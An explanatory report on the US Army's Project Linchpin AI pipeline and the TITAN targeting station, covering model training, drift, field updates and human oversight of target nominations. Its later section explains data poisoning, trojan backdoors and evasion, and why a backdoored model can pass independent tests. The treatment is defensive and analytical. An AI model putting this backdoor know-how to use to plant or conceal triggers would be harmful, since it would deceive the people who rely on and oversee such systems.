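# Project Linchpin: the US Army's plan for trusted AI in TITAN and other sensor systems

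## What Project Linchpin and TITAN are

Project Linchpin was a US Army program, started in 2022, to supply machine-learning models to the Army's intelligence, cyber and electronic warfare sensor systems. The Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node, or TITAN, is a truck-mounted ground station that gathers data from satellites, aircraft and ground sensors and turns it into proposed targets for long-range artillery and missiles. The Army planned for Linchpin to make and maintain the models, and for TITAN to be the first system to run them.

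Both programs address the same problem. The Army's sensors collect far more data than its analysts can examine. Col. Chris Anderson, then the Army's project manager for intelligence systems and analytics, described the problem in a June 2023 Defense One interview, *Inside the US Army’s Plan To Simplify AI For Intel Systems*. The Army held petabytes of intelligence data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), and Anderson thought analysts could not use it in real time unless software first removed the irrelevant data.

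Courtney Coulter, a branch chief at an Army research center, explained in Defense News' *Army developing TITAN system to improve sensor to shooter timeline* (2022) that soldiers at the time assembled targeting data with spreadsheets and sticky notes, switching by hand between separate systems. They did it well, but the method became harder to manage when several targets appeared at once. By the time they finished, the result could be too old to use because a target such as a mobile missile launcher might have driven away.

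### What a model does, and why it needs a pipeline

A model is the trained part of an AI system. It might take an aerial image, which to a computer is a grid of numbers, and return a box around one patch of the picture, the label "launcher" and a confidence of 90%. To train it, developers assemble thousands of images in which people have marked the launchers, and a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output matches the marks, so nobody writes a rule for what a launcher looks like.

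The confidence figure means "right nine times in ten" only if someone has checked the scores against real outcomes. Someone also has to choose the minimum score for a detection to count. With a lower minimum, the system catches more launchers but also raises more false alarms.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a day's imagery shows 10,000 vehicles, of which 20 are launchers, and a model catches 90% of the launchers while wrongly flagging 1% of the other vehicles. It flags 18 launchers and about 100 other vehicles. An analyst then has about 118 vehicles to check instead of 10,000, but only about 15% of the flags are right, and the analyst never sees the two launchers the model missed.

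Maj. Nick Bono and Bharat Patel, two of the officials behind Linchpin, discussed both kinds of error in *Pipeline as a Product* (2023). They wrote that a bad route from a map application makes someone late, whereas a sensor that confuses a school bus with a tank, or misses the tank, could bring catastrophe. In their examples, a missed formation leads to a surprise counterattack, and a false detection leads to civilian deaths.

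Error rates also change after delivery. A model trained on desert imagery may do badly in snow. Engineers call the general problem model drift. In a 2023 DefenseScoop interview, *Project Linchpin aims to set Army on sustainable path toward integrating AI*, Patel explained that when a new type of data arrives from the field and performance slips, the developers have to bring that data back, retrain the model and send out the new version. An enemy can also make a model fail by camouflaging vehicles, corrupting training data or planting hidden behavior in the model.

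This is the reason for the pipeline, the repeated sequence of preparing and labeling data, then training, testing, deploying, monitoring and retraining a model. Technology companies had run such pipelines for years, as Patel acknowledged. The Army's difficulty was running one on classified data and delivering its output to vehicles in the field.

### TITAN, from raw data to a nominated target

TITAN looks like a shipping crate on the back of a big truck, according to Popular Science's *TITAN will help the military make sense of all the data*, but its software matters most. The Army wanted it to replace four older ground systems. More than 140 intelligence analysts and maintainers helped refine its screens and workflows during the early design work, the U.S. Army reported in 2022.

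TITAN uses data from what the Army calls the space, high-altitude, aerial and terrestrial layers for "deep sensing". Richard Thompson, an Army ground-station lead, described this in *TITAN pre-prototype illuminates the way forward* (Lee, 2024) as seeing over the horizon or to the far side of a mountain. He reasoned that rival armies are building weapons with longer range, so the Army has to shoot further, which requires finding targets further away.

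TITAN comes in two main versions. The Advanced version is mounted on a medium tactical truck and has a direct satellite downlink, which saves time. The Basic version is mounted on the smaller Joint Light Tactical Vehicle, the Humvee's successor, and has no downlink. It has to get satellite data from organizations such as the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles the government's satellite imagery, according to Brig. Gen. Ed Barker in AFCEA's *U.S. Army Poised for Next Phase of AI-Enabled TITAN Intelligence Node*. Basic is more mobile, while Advanced has more room for antennas and processing, according to Axios' *Army taps Palantir for 8 AI-fueled TITAN trucks* (2026). The Army intends Advanced for higher headquarters and Basic for lower ones, down to the brigade, a formation of a few thousand soldiers. By 2026 it had also put Basic on a still lighter vehicle. Palantir, a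 data-analysis company, leads the software work, and Anduril, a weapons maker, builds the hardware.

To find targets, TITAN receives images from satellites and drones, and transmissions picked up by antennas. Its models pick out objects of interest, and the software then combines the sources, a step known as fusion. If an image shows a shape resembling a radar truck and radar signals are coming from the same spot, the two clues together are stronger evidence of a target than either alone.

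In DefenseScoop's *Army’s TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award*, from September 2026, Maj. Dell Barnes, a product manager for TITAN, compared finding a target to finding one particular needle in a basket of needles. He said the models discard candidates that lack the right characteristics and recommend the likelier ones, and an analyst approves or rejects each recommendation. An approved target becomes a nomination.

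TITAN sends target nominations to the Army's "fires" network (artillery, missiles and other means of attack), where other software takes over. In the U.S. Army's *Army developing faster, improved data 'kill chain' for lethal and non-lethal fires*, an official described TITAN's task as finding the targets that matter most to a commander, and that of new versions of the artillery's data system as helping to pair targets with weapons. TITAN therefore neither chooses the weapon nor fires it. It also deals mainly with targets that turn up at short notice. According to the Army article *Enabling Fires Modernization* (Nesaw, 2025), a separate intelligence data platform supports slower, more deliberate planning.

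*1st Multi-Domain Task Force (MDTF) Adopts TITAN* (Glidewell, 2024), an Army article, lists faster processing and more accurate targeting among TITAN's benefits but gives no figure for either.

### In the loop or on the loop

In 2023 Anderson promised that there would "always still be a human in the loop". Three years later Barnes said that there would always be a human "on the loop" in target identification and nomination. The Pentagon uses the two phrases to mean different things.

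The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sets out the official definitions, which come from Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, as revised in January 2023. With a human in the loop, a weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. With a human on the loop, the weapon can select and engage targets by itself while an operator monitors it and can stop it. A human out of the loop has no further part once the weapon is active. If the operator does nothing, the process stops with a human in the loop but continues with a human on the loop.

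Barnes gave two answers on that test. "On the loop" implies that TITAN proceeds unless someone intervenes, which is roughly how DefenseScoop explained the phrase. But Barnes also said that the analyst will always be the "approving authority" for any target sent to fires. If every nomination needs approval, a human is in the loop, because an analyst who does nothing blocks the nomination.

The statements are consistent if they describe different steps. In that reading, the software searches, filters and ranks by itself, though an analyst can step in. Nothing goes to the artillery until the analyst agrees, and a commander then decides whether to strike. This is the most natural reading of Barnes's words, though Barnes did not spell it out. This process is more cautious than an early concept described in Aviation Week's *The Weekly Debrief* when the Army still expected to field TITAN in fiscal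 2023. In that concept, the station would send targets to the batteries automatically.

Even on this reading, analysts approve only what the models recommend. In the invented example above, the analyst reviews 118 images and never sees the other 9,882, which include two launchers. Barnes said that ten years ago an analyst would have had to look at every needle in the basket. TITAN is meant to spare analysts that work, so no person checks most of what the software discards. How meaningful the approval is depends on how long an analyst has for each recommendation and what evidence comes with it, and neither officer discussed those details.

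The directive's definitions concern weapons, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the directive does not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. TITAN is an unarmed ground station, so Anderson and Barnes were borrowing the directive's terms, and the analyst's veto seems to come from the Army's own design and procedures.

That boundary is in dispute. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that a software "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, should be treated as a weapon system in its own right. That definition could well include TITAN. The analysis also reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary, worried that a hurried revision might reduce testing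 or limit the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment over the use of force.

### How Linchpin began

Linchpin came out of the Program Executive Office for Intelligence, Electronic Warfare and Sensors, which develops and buys such equipment for the Army. Many of the office's programs had orders to use AI. Anderson told Defense One that most of those orders called only for AI to speed up the kill chain or lighten soldiers' mental load, and that nothing forced anyone to act on them. Building a separate pipeline for each program would have cost too much and required too many scarce engineers, so Patel, who became Linchpin's product lead, proposed a single pipeline for all of them.

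Accounts of when Linchpin began differ by a few weeks. According to the office (PEO IEW&S, 2023), Patel launched the effort in July 2022. Patel told DefenseScoop about making the case for it to the office's leadership in August and briefing a senior Army acquisition official in September. By October the Army had announced that it would make Linchpin a program of record, meaning one with approved requirements and its own budget line.

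Linchpin took longer to reach that status than the announcement suggested. In June 2023 Anderson still called it "very conceptual" and expected it to become a formal program of record by fiscal 2026. *Project Linchpin* (Patel and Anderson, 2024), a slide deck, describes it as the Army's first AI-focused program of record but also places it in a planning phase, with its requirements document still in draft.

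The proposal also aimed to separate AI from the rest of the software. Companies often sell hardware, software and models as one package, and Bono and Patel objected that this limits competition and makes the result harder to trust and secure. Under Linchpin, the government would own the pipeline, and companies would compete to supply its parts and the models. After talking with about 100 companies, Anderson had concluded that none could handle every intelligence source, and he wanted to be free to replace a model when a better one appeared. All three men were arguing for a program it was their job to build, and they said little about the risk that a flaw in a shared model can spread to every system that copies it.

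Much of the thinking behind Linchpin came from Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to apply AI to drone video from the Middle East. Maven faced the same glut of data. Patel had been the Army's technical lead for it, and had helped arrange outside testing of its video models and then put them into operation. Bono had worked on it too, and both thought soldiers had learned from Maven how to describe what they needed from AI, and managers how to deliver it. Anderson also saw Maven as a warning, because it had been expensive and was still not a program of record in mid-2023, though the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency planned to make it one that October. He had seen good ideas fade once their sponsors moved on, and wanted Linchpin to have a secure budget before its own sponsors left.

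TITAN was the obvious first customer because it takes in so many kinds of data. Patel's example was synthetic aperture radar, which builds images from radar echoes and so works at night and through cloud. A model trained to interpret these images for TITAN could, with some adjustment, be used with an aircraft's radar, so the aircraft's program office would not have to hire a company to build one from scratch. Later, the model might run on the aircraft itself and detect objects sooner.

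Anderson's office ran both efforts. Patel had led the ground-station studies that informed TITAN, and Bono had been TITAN's assistant product manager. For fiscal 2024 the Army gave Linchpin no budget entry of its own and mentioned it only under TITAN. In December 2023 an official confirmed to Schere that Linchpin would support TITAN first (*Army's Project Linchpin will initially support TITAN*, 2023).

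The names Linchpin, TITAN and Maven are easy to confuse. Linchpin was to supply AI models, and TITAN is a system that runs them. HigherGov's *Tactical Intel Targeting Access Node (TITAN) EMD*, a third-party summary of the fiscal 2026 budget request, says the Army planned to draw TITAN's AI from Linchpin "and other government sources". Project Maven was the earlier Pentagon program, but "Maven" now also refers to the Maven Smart System, a Palantir product. Janes reported in 2026 that once a human operator approves a target in that system, the software can link sensor to weapon. Palantir also has a part in TITAN, which adds to the confusion.

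## Labeling data, training models and updating them in the field

Project Linchpin's central idea was to separate the AI model from the system that runs it, so that the Army could replace a model that was poor at detecting launchers in TITAN without changing anything else. In 2023 PEO IEW&S, the office responsible for the program, called it a strategy to decouple AI from software through common standards.

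### The argument for one shared pipeline

Bono and Patel concluded in 2023 that one government-owned pipeline should serve all the sensor programs. Their reasons included the drawbacks of packaged products, the shortage of engineers, and security. Without a shared pipeline, they argued, the Army has to either trust every contractor to apply the same strict security or let its training data into environments it does not control. They also expected the pipeline to help small companies, because newcomers often lack both secure facilities and the data to prove that their models work.

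The objection to packaged products justifies buying models separately, but each program could do that and still run its own pipeline. The shortage of engineers justifies sharing one pipeline, and the main argument for government ownership is security.

Linchpin would test each model for its own job and then join the models into one architecture. Andrew Reddie, founder of the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, told the trade magazine European Security & Defence in November 2025 that such a modular design does not necessarily deal with failures that come from combining the parts.

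Suppose TITAN's fusion software ignores any detection with a confidence below 80%. The Army then installs a new detector that distinguishes launchers from trucks better than the old one but gives lower confidence scores, so an obvious launcher gets 70%. Launchers would disappear from the analyst's list, even though the detector passed its own tests and the fusion software works as before.

Jennifer Swanson, the Army's deputy assistant secretary for data, engineering and software, favored modular software but made a related point. In *Digital Modularity*, Swanson (2024) distinguished parts that can exchange data from parts that can replace one another. Open application programming interfaces (APIs), which are published rules for how programs exchange data, make only the exchange possible. A product can have an open API and still depend on its maker's other software. Swanson proposed shared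 design templates, with a working example for developers to copy. Templates would prevent some mismatches, but catching the one with the 80% cutoff requires testing the whole system again after each swap. This retesting slows replacement, and quick replacement was one of the reasons for separating the model.

### From stored data to a running model

Patel and Anderson drew the pipeline in 2024 as a loop of seven stages:

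1. Data holdings: a secure store of government sensor data, which the Army can extend to new types of sensor.
2. Labeling: trusted people mark the examples with the help of automated tools, and synthetic (computer-generated) data adds to the collection.
3. Training: companies and government teams train and tune models in a secure environment.
4. Verification and validation: testers measure the model's performance, try it with the screens its users will see, and check it for tampering.
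5. Deployment: a "model sender" passes the model over cloud and battlefield networks.
6. Use: software in the receiving system, called an inference engine, runs the model on new data.
7. Feedback: the receiving system returns the model's outputs, and data to go with them, so that developers can monitor the model and retrain it.

The sixth stage separates the model from the system. The inference engine stays on the truck and loads the model as a file, much as a music player loads a song.

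Four design principles, which the program abbreviated to TORC, apply to the whole loop: traceability, observability (the O also covers orchestration), replaceability and automated consumption. Patel and Anderson listed these without defining them, but other program statements give a fair idea of what each requires.

Traceability requires a record linking the model on a truck to its version, training data and tests. In DefenseScoop's *Army rethinks its approach to AI-enabled risks via Project Linchpin* (2024), Young Bang, a senior Army acquisition official, described a short form of such a record, a summary card like a baseball card with some statistics about the algorithm and its intended use.

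Observability requires that people can see how the model is performing in use. Bono and Patel promised soldiers something like a car's dashboard at every stage, with a way to send comments back. Orchestration is coordination, such as deciding which version goes to which vehicle and keeping the steps in order.

Officials were bluntest about wanting models to be replaceable. According to AFCEA's *Project Linchpin Aims to Be the Keystone for Army Artificial Intelligence*, Alex Miller, an adviser to the Army's vice chief of staff, told companies in 2023 that models were "disposable" and that the Army hoped to "rip and replace" them. Red Hat, a software company that worked on Linchpin's APIs, also aimed to let the Army swap any component of the pipeline without disturbing the others. A replacement has to accept the same inputs and return its results in the same form, and its scores have to mean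 the same thing, as the invented detector shows.

Automated consumption means that a vehicle can fetch a new model, check it and run it without a visit from an engineer. The model therefore needs a machine-readable description that includes the sensor it was made for and the processor it needs to run. An early Linchpin pilot failed because of a processor problem.

### Labels, and a model that would not run

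In Breaking Defense's *‘Plug and play’*, Anderson said that Army data was "in pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabeled. Where labels existed, they often made sense only to the people who had added them. If one analyst draws a box around a whole launcher and another around only the missile tube, the model is trained on conflicting labels for the same object.

Anderson gave the example of a unit in Central Command, which covers the Middle East. The unit urgently needed to find a particular target and had already labeled some data, but the labels were poor. Linchpin staff and a contractor spent a lot of time and effort redoing them. They then trained a model and gave it to the unit, but it did not work properly on the unit's computers.

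The team had trained the model on machines with GPUs, processors that do many calculations at once and are standard in AI work. The unit's machines had only CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. Software written for GPUs may not start without one, and even if it does, a large model may run too slowly on a CPU to be useful.

This was a small example of the failure Reddie later described, because the fault lay in the combination of a model and a computer. It also supports the program's argument for common standards, since a rule requiring every request for a model to name the processor would have exposed the mismatch before training began.

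Finding useful data was also slow. Patel told DefenseScoop in 2023 that until the Army had a better way to share data, collection teams would have to go to each program office to get it. Only a fraction of the many hours of drone video would help train a model, and people would have to pick it out by hand.

The Army also could not do this just once. Mark Kitz, who then headed the office behind Linchpin, warned companies in 2023 that the early prototypes had used very clean data, while real sensors produced "dirty" data, according to AFCEA. He expected the Army to need many models, whose performance would vary widely from one data set to another. In 2024, Patel told DefenseScoop that a model made for Europe would not work unchanged in the Indo-Pacific because the trees and terrain are different.

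The clearest public measure of progress on labeling is the line "Over 1M+ Labels" in Patel and Anderson's slides. It appears in a list of eleven kinds of help that Linchpin had or wanted from the Pentagon's chief AI office. Only labeling was marked active, and cloud storage and computing power were still marked "Highly Desired!"

A million labels is a substantial amount of work, but the total is a poor guide to how good the resulting models could be. If each image contains 20 vehicles, a million labels cover only 50,000 images, and nearly all of those vehicles might be ordinary trucks. The slides don't break the labels down by target or sensor. They also give no error rate, which matters more because the team had to redo the labels in an earlier pilot.

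Synthetic data could help with rare targets. A simulator can draw a launcher in snow, in forest or under a net, and can label each image automatically because it places the launcher itself. Lyons-Burt (2025) reported in *Army Seeks Input for Project Linchpin AI Modeling, Simulation* that the Army asked industry in early 2025 for modeling and simulation tools to collect and generate training data for Linchpin. However, a model can learn the simulator's quirks, such as shadows that are too clean, and then do badly on real images. Testers therefore still need real examples, including some of the rare targets.

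Alan Shark, an associate professor at George Mason University, had two doubts about whether Linchpin would succeed. He told European Security & Defence that the Army's sensor data had historically been isolated, unlabeled or dirty, and that models would be hard to train and validate without better data. He also thought the Army had too few people with the right skills and would have to rely heavily on contractors, which would make a central, standardized pipeline harder to run.

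Sek Chai, a co-founder of Latent AI, was more hopeful and said that Army programs were already adopting Linchpin's approach. Chai thought companies could develop most of a model beforehand and would need secure facilities only for the parts that involve classified data. Chai's company stood to gain from a market for such models. Dividing the work this way would ease the shortage of staff, but it would help less with the shortage of labels, because commercial developers are least likely to have examples of the foreign launchers the Army wants to find.

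### What a drop in alerts can mean

Model drift can be hard to detect from a model's output. In a hypothetical example, TITAN receives 10,000 images in a day, 100 of which show a launcher. The model correctly flags 90 of those 100 and raises 99 false alarms, so the analyst gets 189 alerts.

The enemy then puts new camouflage on its launchers. There are still 100 launchers, but the model now finds only 50. With the same 99 false alarms, the total number of alerts falls to 149.

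A drop from 189 alerts to 149 looks like good news because the analyst would see the same drop if the enemy had moved launchers away. If the images showed about 55 launchers and the model worked as well as ever, it would find about 50, miss five or six and raise about 99 false alarms, again producing 149 alerts. The degraded model produces the same number of alerts but misses 50 launchers.

The analyst's feedback on alerts alone cannot distinguish the two cases, because in both the analyst confirms about 50 alerts and rejects about 99. The cases differ in the 9,851 images that the model did not flag, so someone has to check a sample of those. A random 1,000 of them would contain about five launchers if camouflage was the cause, and probably none or one if the launchers had left. Reports from troops or other sensors of launchers the model missed would also help.

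Joseph Welch, who led a newer Army network program, described feedback that falls short of this. In the U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025), a transcript of a press call, Welch said he did not expect soldiers to do much model training by hand, and that the actions they took on a model's recommendations would serve as training. He said soldiers could reject false targets quickly because they were no longer "searching everywhere". That saves effort, but it also means that their actions provide training data on the model's false alarms and very little on the targets it misses.

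Bono and Patel knew that camouflage was a threat and proposed fast retraining to counter it. But retraining can begin only after someone notices the problem, and the methods for noticing it were still unsettled in late 2025. European Security & Defence reported that Parsons, a defense contractor, was researching standards for model monitoring with an Army research center.

### Getting the new model to the vehicle

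Once a check finds the missed launchers, the images of them have to go back to the developers. The developers retrain the model on both new and old images, because a model trained only on camouflaged launchers may get worse at finding bare ones.

Sending the corrected model to the vehicles can be slow. A 500-megabyte model would take a little over an hour to send over a link of one megabit per second, if the link holds and nobody else is using it, and about 11 hours at a tenth of that speed. Until the transfer finishes, the vehicle keeps using the old model, which misses half the launchers, and two vehicles in the same unit may label the same image differently.

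Sending images back to the developers also carries a risk, because an enemy can find a vehicle by its radio signals. Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, commander of the 4th Infantry Division, told reporters on the U.S. Army call that commanders needed to choose how much to transmit and how much risk to accept. A commander who stops transmitting to avoid detection also withholds images that the developers need.

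Bradley Boyd, a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, argued in European Security & Defence that the military's networks were not ready to update models in the field. An enemy will change how its equipment looks, he wrote, and the data behind a target-recognition model will soon be out of date. He called the military's transport layer, the radios and satellite links that move data, "insufficient" for sending updates over the air, which would leave vehicles with outdated models.

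Boyd wanted the military to spend more on such infrastructure and less on new applications. He had no direct experience of Linchpin. He thought it looked like "a good start" but found its published material too general to show the project's aims.

The best evidence on Boyd's objection comes from Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), Welch's former program, which aims to put the Army's battlefield data and applications on one network. Minadeo (*Project Linchpin undergoing revamp, name change to match NGC2 advances*, 2025) reported that the Army would consolidate Linchpin under NGC2, so model updates would depend on that network's links.

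The US Government Accountability Office's *Army Modernization* (2026) reports that an Army test report on an early 2026 exercise described those links as resilient and effective, but noted that the exercise had not stressed them to full capacity. The exercise did not test how the data layer and the cloud work together over poor connections, which the Army left for later events.

In a harder exercise that followed in May, a team attacked the network with cyber and electronic weapons, according to *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* (Bailey and Walker, 2026). Some vehicles served as hubs, with enough computing power to run applications locally when the connection was bad. Such a hub lets nearby vehicles keep using a model while they are cut off from the cloud, but the hub needs a working link to receive a new model.

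In July about 10,000 soldiers took NGC2 to the Mojave Desert. Soldiers told DefenseScoop (*'Ready, but not done'*, 2026) that equipment overheated and fairly often had connection problems. Some cooled antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Welch conceded that supplying data and applications to higher headquarters was simpler than getting the right radios and computers to lower-level units.

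These accounts are consistent with Boyd's objection but do not prove it. None of them gives the time a corrected model takes to reach a vehicle that needs it, which would decide the question.

### Retraining near the front

One way to deal with a slow link is to retrain the model near where soldiers use it, at what engineers call the edge. Developers would fine-tune an existing model, adjusting it with a small number of local examples.

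The Army tried something close to this in November 2025 at Fort Carson, Colorado. Breaking Defense's *‘That’s a tank’* (2025) reported that Ellis's division spent a week training models to recognize old vehicles it uses for target practice. A model then identified one as a tank in drone video, and the detection led to an artillery mission.

The one-week turnaround suggests that a unit with engineers on hand can quickly adapt a model to a local target, but the test was easy. Ellis told reporters in the U.S. Army call that the model had worked against a single target whose location the division more or less knew. He said the model made the division faster but had no figure for how much, and the next step was to have it distinguish between several targets. The division also had a good connection. It uploaded the drone video to the cloud, and the people using the models downloaded it from there,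 so the exercise did not show that a vehicle with a poor connection could retrain a model by itself.

Computing power is another limit. Anderson, who had by then moved to the network program, told Heininger (2025) in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* that AI at the strategic level has almost unlimited storage and computing. "Down at the foxhole, it's an entirely different story," he said. In the same article, Welch described enabling developers and soldiers to fine-tune models at the edge as something the Army was still working toward.

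Local retraining also makes models harder to trace. If ten units each adjust their own copy of a model, the Army has ten models to test and track, and one unit's fix does not automatically reach the others.

In August 2026 the Army gave that job to Striveworks, an AI company in Texas. The company is to give NGC2 a registry of models and tools to validate, deploy and monitor them, according to Breaking Defense's *Striveworks to build AI layer for NGC2 at corps level, Army says* (2026). Under the plan, any unit on the network could use a model built by another unit. The corps that will receive the network in fiscal 2027 oversees Army units in the Pacific, where Patel's warning about different trees applies. A unit there that borrows a model trained on wrecks in Colorado would first have to test it on local images.

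## Model provenance, data poisoning and trojans

Tests on local images can show whether a borrowed model suits the terrain, but they may not reveal tampering. An enemy that cannot hide its launchers from American sensors might try to corrupt the model used to find them.

### Poisoning, trojans and evasion

The three main attacks differ in when the attacker acts and what they change. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney (2026) follows the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in separating attacks on a model in training from attacks on one already in use.

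In data poisoning, an attacker changes a model's data before or during training. If an intruder relabels some of the Army's launcher images as fuel trucks, a model trained on those images will learn to mistake launchers for fuel trucks and will miss more launchers wherever the Army uses it.

A trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger the attacker chose. The attacker plants it before the Army deploys the model, by poisoning the training data or altering the model itself. A trojaned model might detect ordinary launchers as well as a clean model but miss every launcher with a particular mark painted on its roof.

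Evasion happens after deployment, when an attacker changes what the sensor detects without changing the model. *SAIPAS* (2025) simulates an attacker who puts reflectors on and near a tank to fool a model that recognizes targets in radar images. Camouflage, which Bono and Patel wanted to counter with fast retraining, is a much older form of evasion.

### Why a tampered model can pass its tests

Suppose the Army tests two models on the same 5,000 images. One is clean, and the other ignores launchers with a particular painted mark. Both get 94% of the images right. If none of the images contains the mark, the hidden behavior never appears, and the testers have no reason to prefer one model to the other.

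A larger test of the same kind would not help much. If the enemy has not yet painted the mark on anything, 50,000 real images would not include it either. If one marked launcher did get into a test of 5,000 images, the tampered model would make one extra error, which would lower its score by 0.02 percentage points and look like an ordinary mistake.

Experiments with real trojans show the same pattern. *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (2025) includes results for four kinds of trojan in image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole picture. The tampered classifiers were right on 92% to 94% of ordinary images. When the trigger was present, the trojans worked 74% to 99.8% of the time.

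According to Courtney, the Pentagon's testing manual requires the government to test a model on data independent of the contractor's training data. This is a good defense against crude poisoning, because a model that learned to call launchers fuel trucks will do badly on correctly labeled images. But it protects poorly against a trojan, since independent testers have no particular reason to include the trigger in their data.

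### Searching for the trigger

Another approach is to examine the model itself. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran a program on this called TrojAI. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods.

Testers use weight analysis to look for statistical oddities in a model's internal numbers, without running the model on any images. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has other models to compare them with. In large models, the traces of a trojan are too faint to stand out.

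Trigger inversion works backward from the model's behavior to find an input pattern that activates the trojan. In the painted-mark example, software would search for a small change to an image that stops the model from detecting launchers. The method needs far more computing, but it was arguably the most successful in the program's competitions.

Methods that worked on one type of AI often failed on another, and the TrojAI teams had to do significant work to adapt them to each new domain. This matters for TITAN because the most studied target is image classification, according to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025). Looking for launchers is a harder task, since the system has to find several objects in one image and draw a box around each.

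*Mirage* (2026) explains why that difference causes trouble. It concerns a trojan in models that detect objects with lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The standard tools for screening training data assume that each input has one label and one set of features, so a suspicious example stands out from others with the same label. But a detector returns a different number of boxes for each scene, and researchers have not settled what the tools should compare.

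Radar images contain speckle, a grainy noise that distorts edges and textures, as *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition* (2026) points out. A defense that relies on those features in photographs may not work on radar images. The paper proposes a defense for radar models that several parties train together without sharing their data. The Army would face a similar problem if units near the front fine-tuned shared models on local images that nobody else had checked.

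TrojAI also found weaknesses that nobody had planted, which Reese and colleagues call "natural" trojans. For example, a model trained on images of cows mostly on grass may come to rely on the grass to recognize them, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much like a deliberate trigger. Radar models may have a similar weakness. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) reports that a recognition model's attention fell more on the background than on the target. Such a model could be easy to fool even if nobody had tampered with it or its training data.

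### Swanson's warning

In April 2024 Jennifer Swanson, an Army software official, told a conference that an enemy might poison the data used to train military AI. "I don't think our data is poisoned now," she said, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Poisoned’ data could wreck AIs in wartime, warns Army software acquisition chief*. Her concern was a future war against an opponent of similar strength.

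Swanson worried less about chatbots, because the Army could train them on verified data in a secure environment. Swanson saw a greater danger in "regular" AI, the algorithms that soldiers would use to make battlefield decisions. TITAN's models are this kind of AI.

Linchpin was meant to provide a trusted and secure pipeline for such models. "Right now, we don't know 100 percent how to do that," Swanson said. The Army had asked perhaps a hundred companies how they did it, and none had a ready answer. Swanson hoped research would produce answers within a year or two.

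Swanson also worried about models that keep learning on the battlefield. Linchpin's models would change only when developers sent a new version, which removes part of that danger. But an enemy could still exploit the feedback stage by putting decoys in front of the sensors. If the people labeling the images took the decoys for real launchers, the next model would learn the mistake.

### From a bill of materials to a baseball card

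If testing cannot rule out tampering, it helps to know a model's provenance, meaning where the model and its data came from and who changed them. In 2023 the Army proposed that contractors supply this information as an AI bill of materials, or AI-BOM.

Software companies already produced software bills of materials, which list a program's components, including any open-source code, so that customers can check them for known weaknesses. According to Breaking Defense's *‘AI-BOM’ bombs*, the AI version would also have outlined the model's training data and potential vulnerabilities.

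Vendors objected that an AI bill of materials (AI-BOM) would expose their intellectual property. A company's model may differ from a competitor's largely because of its data and training method, and a detailed enough list of these could help someone copy it. Young Bang, the acquisition official behind the idea, acknowledged these fears in August 2023 but called the AI-BOM "critical". He said the Army wanted to understand security risks and had no plan to reverse-engineer anyone's product.

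On April 22, 2024, Bang announced that the Army would instead ask for the "summary card", which contains a few statistics and a statement of intended use. Demarest reported that Patel told journalists the Army needed to know how the original model was trained, "who touched that model" and whether anyone could have poisoned it. Nothing in Bang's description suggests that the card would include this information.

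The two documents compare as follows against the three attacks.

| Attack | What the Army could learn from the AI-BOM | What it could learn from the summary card |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | That training data came from a source it distrusts, but not that a trusted source contains bad labels | At most, that the model scores poorly |
| Trojan | That the vendor started from a model of doubtful origin, but not what the trigger is | Probably nothing, because the scores look normal |
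| Evasion | Little, because the attacker never touches the model or its data | Only whether the vendor intended the model for the conditions at hand |

A vendor cannot disclose an attack it does not know about, so neither document would be much help in detecting one. The AI-BOM would be most useful after someone else had discovered the problem. If the Army learned that an attacker had poisoned a public collection of aerial images, it could use the AI-BOMs on file to find every model trained on that collection and withdraw them the same day. If it had only summary cards, it would have to ask each vendor and wait for the answers.

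Courtney, a Navy lieutenant writing for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, proposed in April 2026 to bring the idea back as a standard for the whole department. This AI-BOM would have seven parts:

- a model card, with the model's design, origin, performance and known biases;
- a data card, covering where the training and test data came from, how people labeled them and what they lack;
- the history of how the developers trained the model;
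- any pre-trained models inside it, with their origins and licenses;
- the software it depends on;
- the results of tests in which people deliberately attacked the model;
- the government's rights in each component.

The attack test results improve security the most because they can reveal weaknesses that nobody has reported, while the other parts record a model's history and ordinary performance. Courtney found that neither the testing manual nor the latest defense law made attack tests a formal phase of model testing, so a system could pass its performance tests and still be easy for an enemy to fool.

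### What the law requires

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026 became law on December 18, 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the defense secretary 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to put in place an AI security policy covering model tampering and supply-chain attacks. It also required the secretary to report on the department's existing practices by August 31.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the secretary to develop a security framework that covers data poisoning and tampering, and then to change the procurement rules so that AI contractors must follow it. The secretary must also weigh these protections against how much they would slow AI development. The section sets a deadline for a progress update to Congress but not for finishing the framework.

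Neither section requires an AI-BOM. According to Courtney, the act's explanatory statement supports applying existing software bill-of-materials policies to AI "where feasible", which gives the department wide discretion over whether to do so.

Bynum (2026), a lawmaker, sought stricter requirements in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which proposed to bar the Pentagon from buying products that use AI unless the contractor supplied a detailed bill of materials. The list would include each model's lineage, the origin of its data, and a history of who modified the components, when and why. It would also include integrity references, such as a cryptographic hash. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and the code changes if anyone alters the file. Checking it would expose tampering between the vendor and the truck, but not a trojan already in the model when the vendor computed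 the hash.

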